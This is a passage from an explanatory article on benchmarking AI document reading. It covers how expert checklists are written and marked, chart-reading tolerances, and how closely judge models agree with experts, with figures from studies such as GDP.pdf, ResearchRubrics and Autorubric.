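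Each skill tag applies to a whole question, not to a checklist item, and most questions have several tags. If a model fails a question tagged with both cross-referencing and multi-page tables, the tags do not show which skill it lacked, though the failed checklist items might.

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, an independent rerun, includes the full checklist for a question about a medical review. The question asks which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, are linked to mutations in the gene TNXB, and how to tell them apart. Ten of the eleven items require the answer to report a detail from the review, such as the main subtype or its inheritance pattern. Four of these cover one symptom each: flexible joints, soft skin, stretchy skin and easy bruising. The answer shown, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, listed all four in a single line. It met ten of the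 eleven items but failed the question because it presented a related syndrome as a separate subtype, which the last item forbids.

This checklist tests completeness well, but it may miss the most important error. Garre and colleagues say that models typically go wrong on this question by treating TNXB as a marker for another subtype, hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos, which, according to the review, has no diagnostic genetic marker. None of the eleven items directly checks for this mistake. One requires the answer to state that too little of the gene's product is associated with hypermobile features, which is true but could encourage the same confusion.

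### GDP.pdf's results

Garre and colleagues gave each model the original PDFs and no tools. They ranked the models by strict pass rate, the share of questions on which a model met every item, averaged over five runs of 100 questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 30.7%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 29.8%. Three of the seventeen models tied for last with 2%. The top score doesn't quite fit the description, because five full runs of 100 questions can only give a multiple of 0.2%. Three runs with 92 passes in total would give 30.7%.

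As of 11 November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led Garre and colleagues' public leaderboard with 35%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol scored 26.4%, below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, below Claude Fable 5. In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon first with 33.4%. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis does some preparation and text recognition on the PDFs itself.

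Models with these low scores can still meet many of the checklist items. In an earlier table from Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 passed 25% of the questions but met 76.8% of the items on average. The weakest model on that measure passed 2% and met 40%. If other checklists resemble the one for TNXB, much of this partial credit comes from reporting facts.

Garre and colleagues describe the differences between skills but do not publish a score for each one. The hardest tasks included floor plans and other spatial tasks, dense technical plots, and long, noisy documents with amendments. Models did better when they only had to look something up in one table or figure. Document length did not predict difficulty well, and several of the hardest questions were a single line about one table or figure.

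### Checking that an item needs the sources

An item tests reading only if an answer cannot meet it without the sources. The simplest check is to ask a model the question without the sources. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,519 questions about very long professional documents, gives a judge model each candidate question alone and drops the question if the judge can infer the answer from general knowledge or from the question's wording. This filter rejected more candidates than any other.

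Evaluators can also apply the check to individual items by marking an answer that a model writes without the sources. Item 6 on the bus checklist would probably fail this check, because a cautious model might still write that the available evidence cannot separate the effects of fares and closures. A more specific version of the item would require the answer to say that the closures and the higher fares overlapped from June to August, but it would reject answers that give other good reasons, such as the chart's lack of separate figures for each route.

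Questions are especially useful when general knowledge gives the wrong answer, because a model that ignores the document will fail them. GDP.pdf's question about titanium pipe is an example.

XL-DocBench also has a removal test similar to the one in *BizCompass*, but for chapters or sections of long documents. If *U* is the set of sections that a question should depend on, the question passes only if, for every section *u* in *U*, a judge model cannot answer it from the others:

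> for all *u* in *U*, the question is not answerable from *U* without *u*

On the bus checklist, items 1, 2 and 3 each depend on one source, item 4 depends on the chart and Passage A, and item 5 depends on all three sources. An item that depends on two or more sources doesn't always test inference. For example, an answer can't meet "Fares rose in June and two routes closed in March" without both passages, but the item only combines two facts. A writer could split this compound item in two without losing anything.

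The check can also miss sources that matter. If a second newspaper article gave the date of the fare rise, removing either article alone would change nothing, even though the answer depends on having one of them. The evaluator would have to remove both to detect this.

XL-DocBench's results show that removing sections is only a rough filter. The pipeline was designed to produce questions that need several sections, but human experts found that 416 of the finished questions, or 27%, had all their evidence on one page. The pipeline proposed an average of 9.1 pages of evidence per question, and the experts marked 2.3. One likely reason is that the judge checks early drafts based on summaries of the sections, and the pipeline then rewrites them using the full text. A draft that needed two sections may need only one after the rewrite, so it makes sense to repeat the check on the final wording.

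XL-DocBench also includes 218 questions, 14% of the total, whose correct answer is "None" because the documents do not support any other answer. A system that always answered "None" would get all of these right but fail the other questions, which is a good reason to mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In checklist grading, an evaluator can also require the system to state what information is missing.

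### Tolerances for values read off charts

People cannot read exact values from most charts, so an item about a charted value needs a tolerance. ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about single charts, accepts numbers within 5% of the correct one. A fixed percentage is simple, but it suits some readings much better than others.

Suppose the bus chart shows 50,000 journeys a week in February and 42,000 in August, and a careful reader can place each point to within 500 journeys. Both readings are accurate to about 1%. The fall between them is 8,000, but errors in opposite directions could make it as low as 7,000 or as high as 9,000. A 5% tolerance on the fall would allow an error of only 400, so a careful reader's answer could fail. The tolerance for a difference should therefore be based on the possible errors in both readings.

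On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. If a reader can place a point to within a twentieth of the distance from 10 to 100, the value may be wrong by a factor of 10<sup>0.05</sup>, or about 12%, anywhere on the axis. A tolerance of 5% would then be too strict. On a linear axis, the possible error is a fixed amount, so it is a larger percentage of a small value than of a large one.

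A tolerance also needs to be narrow enough to exclude the mistake the item is meant to catch. On a datasheet with one curve for each wavelength, the next curve might be only 10% away, so a 12% tolerance would accept a reading from the wrong curve. The evaluator could ask about a point where the curves are further apart, or add an item that checks which curve the answer used. Counts usually need no tolerance, so if a floor plan has nine windows, an answer of ten should be marked wrong.

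Dates on a chart raise a similar problem. Item 1 gives March as the start of the fall in ridership, and a fair marker would probably accept "between February and March". The argument about fares requires only that the fall began before June, so April could count as correct too. But then the item would no longer test whether the model had read the chart carefully.

The expert who writes the reference answer often also has to read the chart by eye, which adds another source of error. Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *SynthDocBench* by generating 200 artificial reports and storing the data behind every chart. They ask for exact values that the surrounding text does not reveal. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher counts as correct.

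All eight models that Verma and colleagues tested did worse when they had to combine a chart with text in a distant section than when they only had to read a chart or table. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 75.9% of the chart-reading questions right and 62.8% of the combined ones. These models are now several generations old, and the two sets contain different questions, so the gap may be a different size for current models. But a high score on isolated charts is weak evidence that a model can use a chart in an argument.

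### Why inference is hard to test

An answer can contain every fact that an inference needs and still not make it:

> Ridership fell from March. Fares rose in June. Two routes were closed from March to August. Ridership recovered in September, although fares stayed up.

Every sentence in the answer is true, and a reader can easily infer that the closures explain the pattern better than the fares do. But the answer doesn't include that conclusion, so it should fail items 4 and 5. A judge model may still fill in the missing step and give credit for both items.

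An item that explicitly requires the evidence and the conclusion together, like those from Nie and colleagues' compiler, makes this less likely. But it also penalises a concise writer who leaves an obvious step to the reader, and it can reward a model for adding phrases such as "this suggests" to every paragraph.

In *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), scientists wrote research questions and a ten-point checklist for each one. One checklist item, for a question about a family of dyes called phthalocyanines, gives a full point to an answer that describes how certain compounds gain and lose electrons and relates this to their electronic structure. An answer that describes the pattern but doesn't clearly relate it to the structure gets half a point. This partial credit separates knowledge from reasoning, but the marker has to decide what counts as a clear connection.

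Even trained markers seem to find reasoning harder to judge than factual knowledge. For *ALICE*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) collected over 16,000 short answers from German school students. Experts gave separate marks for answering the question, using the right concepts, and showing skills such as reasoning. They agreed less about skills than about concepts in all three science subjects. In chemistry, agreement was 0.86 for concepts and 0.65 for skills, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

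Sun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.63 between the marks for answering the question and the marks for showing the skills, so some students reasoned well but got the answer wrong, and others got it right without reasoning well. An item that checks only the final answer cannot detect either case.

Multiple-choice questions remove the marker's judgement, but how hard an inference looks can depend on the wrong options offered. In Sui and colleagues' tests, the best models chose the most plausible connection between a literary feature and its context 91% of the time, but matched features to contexts at most 47% of the time. A language model had written the wrong options for the first task, and they may have been too easy to rule out.

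### Correct conclusions from faulty reading

A model can also reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If it misreads the bus chart and puts the start of the fall in January, it will still conclude that the June fare rise did not start the fall. This answer would get full marks on a checklist with only one item, on whether fares started the fall.

The same thing could happen with a GDP.pdf question that Surge AI describes, in which a claims handler has photos of a roof and a map of a hailstorm, and wants to know whether there is hail damage and whether the storm of 8 May caused it. The models missed visible damage in the photos and placed a house inside the hail zone when the map showed it outside. A model that made only the first mistake would correctly say that the storm had caused no hail damage to that house, but for the wrong reason.

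Marking intermediate steps catches many of these cases. On the bus checklist, the answer that gives January fails item 1 but meets item 4. This seems fair, because the model misread the chart but drew a valid conclusion from its misreading. FrontierScience's checklists mark intermediate steps throughout, giving points for equations and explanations, and seven points out of ten count as a success.

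Marking steps also has drawbacks. An answer that leaves out a routine step loses points even if the writer did that step correctly, and one that takes another valid route may miss several items. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checklists are less objective than comparing a final number or expression with a key. Experts also have to spend time writing and checking each extra step. Marking steps makes most sense when the correct conclusion is easy to guess, as with the bus question, which many people would answer with "yes" or "no".

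### Errors carried from one item to another

When items follow the steps of an argument, one early error can make an answer fail several of them. Suppose a model misreads the chart and answers that ridership began to fall in July, a month after fares rose, so higher fares must be the cause. The answer fails items 1 and 4 and incurs the penalty in item 7.

Wang and colleagues ask for independent items, but this is difficult to achieve in a derivation. One of their questions concerns waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, where the electrons' temperature depends on direction. The answer must derive a general formula containing a term proportional to *ω* + *ℓAΩ* for each harmonic *ℓ*. Here *ω* is the wave's frequency, *Ω* is the frequency at which electrons circle the magnetic field, and *A* depends on the difference in temperature. Keeping only the first two harmonics, with positive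 weights *X*₁ and *X*₂, gives

> *X*₁(*ω* + *AΩ*) + *X*₂(*ω* + 2*AΩ*)

The wave is unstable when this sum is negative, which means that

> *A* < −(*ω*/*Ω*) × (*X*₁ + *X*₂)/(*X*₁ + 2*X*₂)

The general formula and the two-harmonic version are worth one point each, and the condition for instability is worth 1.5. If a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus in the general formula but does everything else correctly, it loses all three items, or 3.5 points out of ten, and its answer falls below the threshold for success.

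A question of this kind in GDP.pdf asks how many windows of the most prominent type are on the first floor of a building plan. A model must find the type in a schedule on one page and then count its labels on a drawing on another. If it picks the wrong row of the schedule, it will probably give the wrong number even if it counts the labels for that row correctly.

British school examiners handle this with a rule called error carried forward, which lets a student who makes a mistake in one step still earn marks for later steps that follow correctly from it. A checklist item could apply the same rule by requiring the answer to compare the two dates correctly, whatever date it gives for the fall, rather than to state that the fall came before the fare rise. The answer that says July would then get credit for the comparison, but not for the reading or its conclusion about the cause.

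This rule is a fairer test of reasoning, but it gives credit for steps that lead to a false conclusion, and a false conclusion is little use to the bus company. It also makes marking harder. A judge can compare two dates using only the answer, but for the plasma question it would have to redo the algebra with the wrong sign. The rule makes no difference under a strict pass rate, because the first error already fails the question.

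The evaluator can instead split the question so that counting no longer depends on reading the schedule. One question would name the window type and test only counting, and another would test reading the schedule. This would make failures easier to diagnose, but the estimator who submitted the task presumably needed both steps done together.

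## How a judge model marks items, and how well it agrees with experts

Marking one answer against the bus checklist takes only seven decisions, but Sharma and colleagues needed 7,779 to test three research systems on ResearchRubrics. When a judge model makes this many decisions, evaluators can check it by having experts mark some of the same answers.

### One marking call

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that marks checklists in a typical way. It sends the judge model a separate request for each item. Each request contains marking instructions, the question, the answer and the item, and the evaluator can add a reference answer or a few marked examples. The judge returns a verdict (met, not met or cannot assess) and a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence from the answer. The reply is in JSON, a format that software can read directly.

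Suppose the judge is marking the earlier bus answer that blames the fare rise and adds that the closures from March to August made things worse. For the first item, the record might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | The fall began in March. |
| Verdict | Not met |
| Explanation | The answer gives March as the start of the route closures but gives no date for the start of the fall. |

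A judge model might mark the item as met just because it finds the word "March". A reviewer would probably catch this mistake by reading the model's explanation, which is the main reason to ask for one. But the explanation doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

Item 7 is a penalty, so "met" means that the answer has the fault of blaming the fare rise. The judge only decides whether the fault is there, and the software subtracts the points. If the judge answers "cannot assess", the evaluator's settings determine whether the item drops out of the score, earns partial credit or counts as a failure.

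In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used ten-item checklists to grade research plans. Their judge was also given seven general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific and should not overlook important flaws. For each item, the judge listed the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violated, and the item counted as met only if there were none. They also found that smaller judge models were often too lenient. Telling the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of a stronger model.

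A judge may give different verdicts in response to the same request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna mark 82 answer-item pairs twice, and it gave the same verdict on 71. Those items used rating scales, so yes-or-no verdicts may be more stable. Autorubric can repeat its own random choices, such as the order of the possible ratings, but it can't control the randomness inside the model. Evaluators therefore need to save the original verdicts.

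### One item at a time or the whole checklist

A judge can also mark the whole checklist in one call. This takes less computation because the model reads the answer only once, but the verdicts may influence each other. When people rate several qualities together, a good impression of one tends to raise their ratings of the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. On the bus checklist, a judge that has just given credit for the order of events (item 4) might too readily give credit for the argument from the recovery (item 5).

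In the decision-model study, Rao and Callison-Burch tried both procedures with three inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-checklist calls for the first two models and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. The extra cost is modest given the number of extra calls, and the study's main findings were the same with both procedures.

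*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods using five models. One method gives the model the whole scoring guide in a single call. Another makes a separate yes-or-no call for each item and adds up the results. The team tested both on 48 answers to biology questions, with checklists of 1 to 22 items, and on 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. Biologists with doctorates had scored all the answers and attempts. The table gives the average difference between the model's score and the biologists', as a share of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

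| Judge model | Biology, one call | Biology, one call per item | DNA orders, one call | DNA orders, one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's is large. On the DNA orders, the single call did better with every model. Dev and colleagues recommend a single call as the default, and suggest trying separate calls for small models or long checklists.

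In the report's headline result, the single call reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judge models that also marked everything in one call. This mainly shows the benefit of using a better model, so it doesn't establish that a single call is the best of the five methods. The table is more relevant, but all five models in it are now old, and none of the tasks involves combining documents.

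The other three methods usually did no better than the single call, and sometimes much worse. One has a model rewrite the scoring guide before grading. Another uses software to search for a better prompt by testing candidates on artificial examples. The third, which Dev and colleagues call criteria decomposition, has a model divide a general scale into weighted sub-criteria. When GPT-4o graded school essays, its error was 0.119 with a single call and 0.155 with decomposition. On a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. These results are weak evidence against checklists in general, because a model wrote the sub-criteria from a general scale, whereas an expert writes a checklist for a particular question.

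Dev and colleagues also measured errors only in total scores, which can hide errors on individual items. If a judge wrongly gives credit for item 1 on the bus checklist and wrongly denies it for item 5, the total is still correct. An evaluator who wants to know which items an answer failed, or who uses a strict pass rate, needs a judge that marks each item correctly.

### Measuring agreement on items

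The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. This can look impressive when most items are met. Suppose an expert and a judge model mark the same 100 items:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 86 | 4 |
| Expert: not met | 8 | 2 |

The judge model and the experts agree on 88 of the 100 items, but the judge identifies only two of the ten items that the experts marked as not met. A judge that marked every item as met without reading the answers would agree with the experts on 90.

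Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

> κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

In this example, the expert marks 90% of the items as met and the judge 94%. If they chose at random at those rates, they would agree 85.2% of the time (0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.19. For the judge that marks everything as met, kappa is 0. If the expert and the judge had each marked half the items as met, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

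Macro-F1 deals with the same problem by scoring each verdict separately. For "not met", the judge's precision is 2/6, because the expert agreed with two of its six "not met" verdicts. Its recall is 2/10, because it found two of the expert's ten. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore 0.25. The F1 for "met" is 0.93, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.59. The rare verdict counts as much as the common one, so the judge that marks everything as met gets only 0.47.

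Goel and colleagues' judge models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on whether part of a research plan raised ethical problems, but kappa was below 0.25. Nearly all the plans were ethically sound, so even careless judges would usually have agreed.

### Two verdicts or three

If an answer to the bus question mentions the route closures but not when they ended, a third verdict of "partly met" seems fairer than a yes or no.

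For ResearchRubrics, nine experts marked 303 research reports as satisfying each item fully, partially or not at all. Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with all three verdict options, and from 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" counted as not met. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

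The experiment doesn't fully support this, because neither the experts nor the models marked the items with a plain yes or no. The team merged two of the three verdicts afterwards, which removes every disagreement between "partially" and "not at all". Three-level scores also tend to be lower simply because there are more verdicts to choose from. A marker who guesses among equally common verdicts gets a macro-F1 of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. A fairer test would have one group of markers use two levels from the start and another group use three.

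Partial credit raised every score by 6 to 8 points but did not change the order of the systems. Google's research agent scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

A third verdict, "partly", is probably most useful when the item defines it in advance, as Nie and colleagues' compiler does for half credit. Otherwise, each marker has to decide how much is enough.

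Longer rating scales make exact agreement harder still. Rao and Callison-Burch built 100 artificial chatbot conversations for the Autorubric study and had Gemini 3 Flash grade them. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no item about factual accuracy. On four rating scales for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. The items also differ in subject, so scale length may not explain the whole gap.

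The wording of items can matter more than the number of verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested item wording with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and two verdicts. Short examples raised macro-F1 by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, while model-rewritten items lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing. They think the rewriting changed the meaning of the items, in which case the judge was no longer marking quite the same things as the experts.

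### How closely judges match experts

The table below compares judge models' verdicts on individual yes-or-no items with people's. Only ResearchRubrics involves work across many documents, and the systems it tests find their own sources instead of receiving a fixed set. The other studies cover single answers in medicine, chemistry and machine learning.

| Study | What the judges marked | Several documents? | Agreement with people |
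|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Research reports | Usually | Macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
| HealthBench | Chatbot replies about health | No | Macro-F1 of 0.71 |
| Goel and colleagues | Machine-learning research plans | No | Kappa of 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Autorubric | Students' chemistry answers | No | 78% to 81% of verdicts |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, decision models | Chemistry answers and health replies | No | 70% to 81% of verdicts |

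Later papers often use HealthBench, an early large study from 2025, as a reference point. Sharma and colleagues point out that their judges exceeded its figure of 0.709. The two benchmarks have different items, judges and experts, so the higher figures don't show that research reports are easier to mark.

Judge models and experts agreed much less in Goel and colleagues' study, mostly because the judges marked items as unmet when the experts thought the plan met them. The team recruited 25 machine-learning experts to assess two plans for each of 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The judges agreed with the majority of experts 89% to 98% of the time when the majority thought a plan did not meet an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the majority thought it did.

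The published percentages imply that the experts, by majority vote, marked about 84% of items as met for one set of plans, while GPT-5 Thinking marked only about a quarter. Much of this gap probably comes from different standards. The experts tended to give credit if a plan addressed an item even imperfectly, while the judges, under their usual procedure, fail an item if the relevant part of the plan violates any of the seven guidelines. A consistently strict judge can still rank plans correctly, but its score doesn't estimate how many items an expert would accept.

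Judges are sometimes more lenient than people. In the chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash's overall scores averaged 0.17 above the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Two judges can also differ considerably. For the Autorubric study, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports on 65 questions about AI research, another task that requires combining many sources. Claude gave the reports by OpenAI's system an average score of 62.0%, while Gemini gave them 77.1%.

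The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the items in these reports, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the items that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. Both judges ranked Google's system first and OpenAI's second, but the gap was statistically significant only with Claude as judge. The choice of judge can therefore affect whether one of two close systems appears better.

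General-purpose judges may fall short partly because written items leave out some of what expert markers expect. In the chemistry results, teaching assistants had marked students' answers against 27 yes-or-no items, and Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% of their verdicts without examples and 80.7% with five. RoBERTa, a small and much weaker language model from 2019, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on the assistants' own marking. It had probably learned expectations that the items do not mention, such as how much detail the assistants wanted.

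### Panels of judges and shared mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges can improve accuracy if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each mark 80% of items correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% of items (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on 80%, so the extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

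Panels have gained little over the best single judge. In the Autorubric chatbot test, a panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.1 8B matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. The other two models were weaker and could outvote it. Asking Gemini several times and combining its verdicts improved agreement by at most 1.1 points. On the research plans, the majority verdict of Goel and colleagues' three judges agreed with the experts on 45% of items for one set of plans and 46% for the other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone agreed on 53% and 59%.

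Rao and Callison-Burch's decision-model study gives the clearest evidence that judges share mistakes. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The study tested two, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, alongside language models. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, but each decision model did significantly worse than the language models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Since the two kinds of judge work differently, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

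The judges mostly made the same mistakes. The study's 5,003 combinations of answer and item came from nine sets of material, including student essays, chatbot dialogues and answers to questions on Reddit. In all seven sets that used mainly rating scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. On assistants' replies, for example, the average kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. This version of kappa penalizes large differences in rating more than small ones.

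Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 errors that Jev was most confident about in each of the seven sets, 84 in total. Three language models marked the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Judges with similar general tendencies would sometimes make the same errors, so the team estimated how often to expect this from how often each model gave the same wrong rating to other answers that people had rated the same way on that item. The predicted rate was only 50.3%. For Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 47.9%. Using more expensive language models, or having them reason for longer, made little difference.

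Rao and Callison-Burch's data cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. The models may have learned similar habits from similar training data, they may all read items too literally, or they may lack conventions that the human markers followed but nobody wrote into the items. On essays by English learners, the human markers gave one of the top two ratings 36.3% of the time. Jev and the three language models did so at most 4.2% of the time, perhaps because the written descriptions of those ratings sounded more demanding than the markers took them to be.

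If two judges both fill in an inference that an answer to the bus question leaves out, their agreement shows only that the verdict is repeatable. These figures come mostly from rating scales, and none of the material required combining documents, so judges could share errors at quite a different rate on yes-or-no items about several sources.

### When experts disagree

Experts make mistakes too. If an expert marks 90% of items correctly, even a perfect judge would agree with that expert only 90% of the time. A judge that was also right 90% of the time, but made its mistakes independently, would agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 82% could therefore mean that the judge is as good as the expert. To find out, the evaluator needs at least two experts to mark the same items, and can then compare how often the judge agrees with them with how often they agree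 with each other.

On some tasks, experts hardly agree with each other. In Goel and colleagues' study, all three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 research goals. Experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and if each had picked it at random at that rate, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals. Choosing between plans is harder than marking an item, but the experts' disagreement helps explain why the judge models' majority reached a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' majority on the same choice.

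A judge model can match people's average rating more often than an individual rater does without assessing the answers well. On the decision-model study's set of answers to Reddit questions, individual raters matched the average of the other raters 55.4% of the time, and the judges matched the raters' average 65% to 72% of the time. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the raters' average 68.1% of the time, so the judges may have been responding to style as much as to content.

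Disagreement between people also makes it harder to count a judge's errors. Of Jev's most confident errors, 72 were on answers that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of these. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. They still show that the judge models lean the same way, but they are weaker evidence that the models are wrong.

### Planted faults in research reports

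An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting a known fault into an answer and testing whether the judge detects it. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and combine them in long reports. A language model edited only one passage to introduce a specific fault, such as an unsupported claim. Two people with graduate-level training checked that the fault appeared only in the edited version.

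The benchmark has 200 faults in reports, 140 in the agents' reasoning and 132 in their use of tools. A judge scores the original and the version with the fault separately, and succeeds only if it scores the original higher. A tie counts as a miss, so random guessing would succeed less than half the time.

The best of fourteen judges caught 47.5% of the faults in reports, 45.7% in reasoning and 54.5% in tool use. The judges included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. One of the weakest, Qwen3-32B, caught none of the reasoning faults, most likely because it gave both versions the same score.

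These judges rated every report on the same general qualities, such as relevance, faithfulness to the sources and how well it combined information, rather than using question-specific checklists. A small fault in a long report may not change such a rating even if the judge notices it. A checklist item about that exact fault would probably catch it more often, but the checklist's writer would have to anticipate the fault.

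The judges did better when Wang, He and colleagues had them score short passages instead of whole reports. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Rating separate qualities also helped. Gemini caught only 23.2% of the faults when it gave each passage a single overall score. But for faults that depend on the whole text, such as a report that drifts away from the question, the judges did better when they read all of it. In a multi-passage answer, a judge can easily check a date in a single sentence, but it has to read both the conclusion and the evidence to find that they contradict each other.

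## What the judge gains from the reference answer and the source texts

An evaluator can use a reference answer to write the checklist and can also give it to the judge model during marking. Garre and colleagues use it only to write and test the GDP.pdf checklists. During marking, their judge has neither the reference answer nor the PDF, so each checklist item has to contain everything the judge needs.

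### Marking from the items alone

Garre and colleagues withhold the reference answer so that it cannot anchor the judge. Item 6 on the bus checklist, for example, requires only that the answer recognise that the sources do not allow the two effects to be separated exactly. An answer could meet it by pointing out that the closures and the higher fares overlapped all summer. The reference answer also mentions that the fare rise may have made the fall worse, and a judge that had just read this might fail an answer for omitting it. The judge could also credit an answer with an argument that appears only in the reference.

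A judge given only the checklist items cannot check claims that the items do not cover. Suppose an answer meets all six creditable items but adds that ridership fell by half. If the chart shows a fall from 50,000 journeys a week to 42,000, the true drop is about a sixth, but the judge cannot tell without seeing the chart.

### Marking with and without an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much judges rely on each part of the marking material, using 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations in subjects from Chinese to chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the questions from the published exam papers, along with any official answers and marking criteria.

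Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set containing the official answers. The same six combinations of model and effort then each marked all eight sets three times, giving 3,456 marks (24 × 8 × 6 × 3). The blank set always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks.

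Lin measures agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

> ICC = *σ*²<sub>answers</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>answers</sub> + *σ*²<sub>judges</sub> + *σ*²<sub>residual</sub>)

Here *σ*²<sub>answers</sub> is the variance between answers, *σ*²<sub>judges</sub> is the variance from some judges being more generous overall than others, and *σ*²<sub>residual</sub> is all remaining variance, such as that from one judge disliking one answer. An ICC of 1 means which judge marks an answer makes no difference, and an ICC of 0 means the scores do not distinguish between answers.

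The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose different judges' marks for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.05, or a variance of 0.0025. If the answers' own scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.04/0.0425, or 0.94. If that standard deviation is only 0.04, the ICC is 0.0016/0.0041, or 0.39, although the judges are just as consistent. Six of Lin's questions, mostly essays, had no published criteria, and their ICC was only 0.466. The judges disagreed about individual answers no more than they did on most other questions, but the ICC was low because they gave every answer nearly the same mark.

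The choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. When Luna answered with high instead of low effort, its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934, but changing a judge's effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheaper judges. The two most expensive judges agreed less with each other (ICC 0.813) than the two cheapest did (0.913).

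Lin also found no sign that judges favoured long answers or their own model family. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but their average scores were similar, at 0.875 for Sonnet and 0.868 for Luna. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. A likely explanation is that an answer covering more of the required points is both longer and better. As a judge, Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet gave its own 0.864 and Luna's 0.861. With only one model from each family, this is limited evidence about family preference in general.

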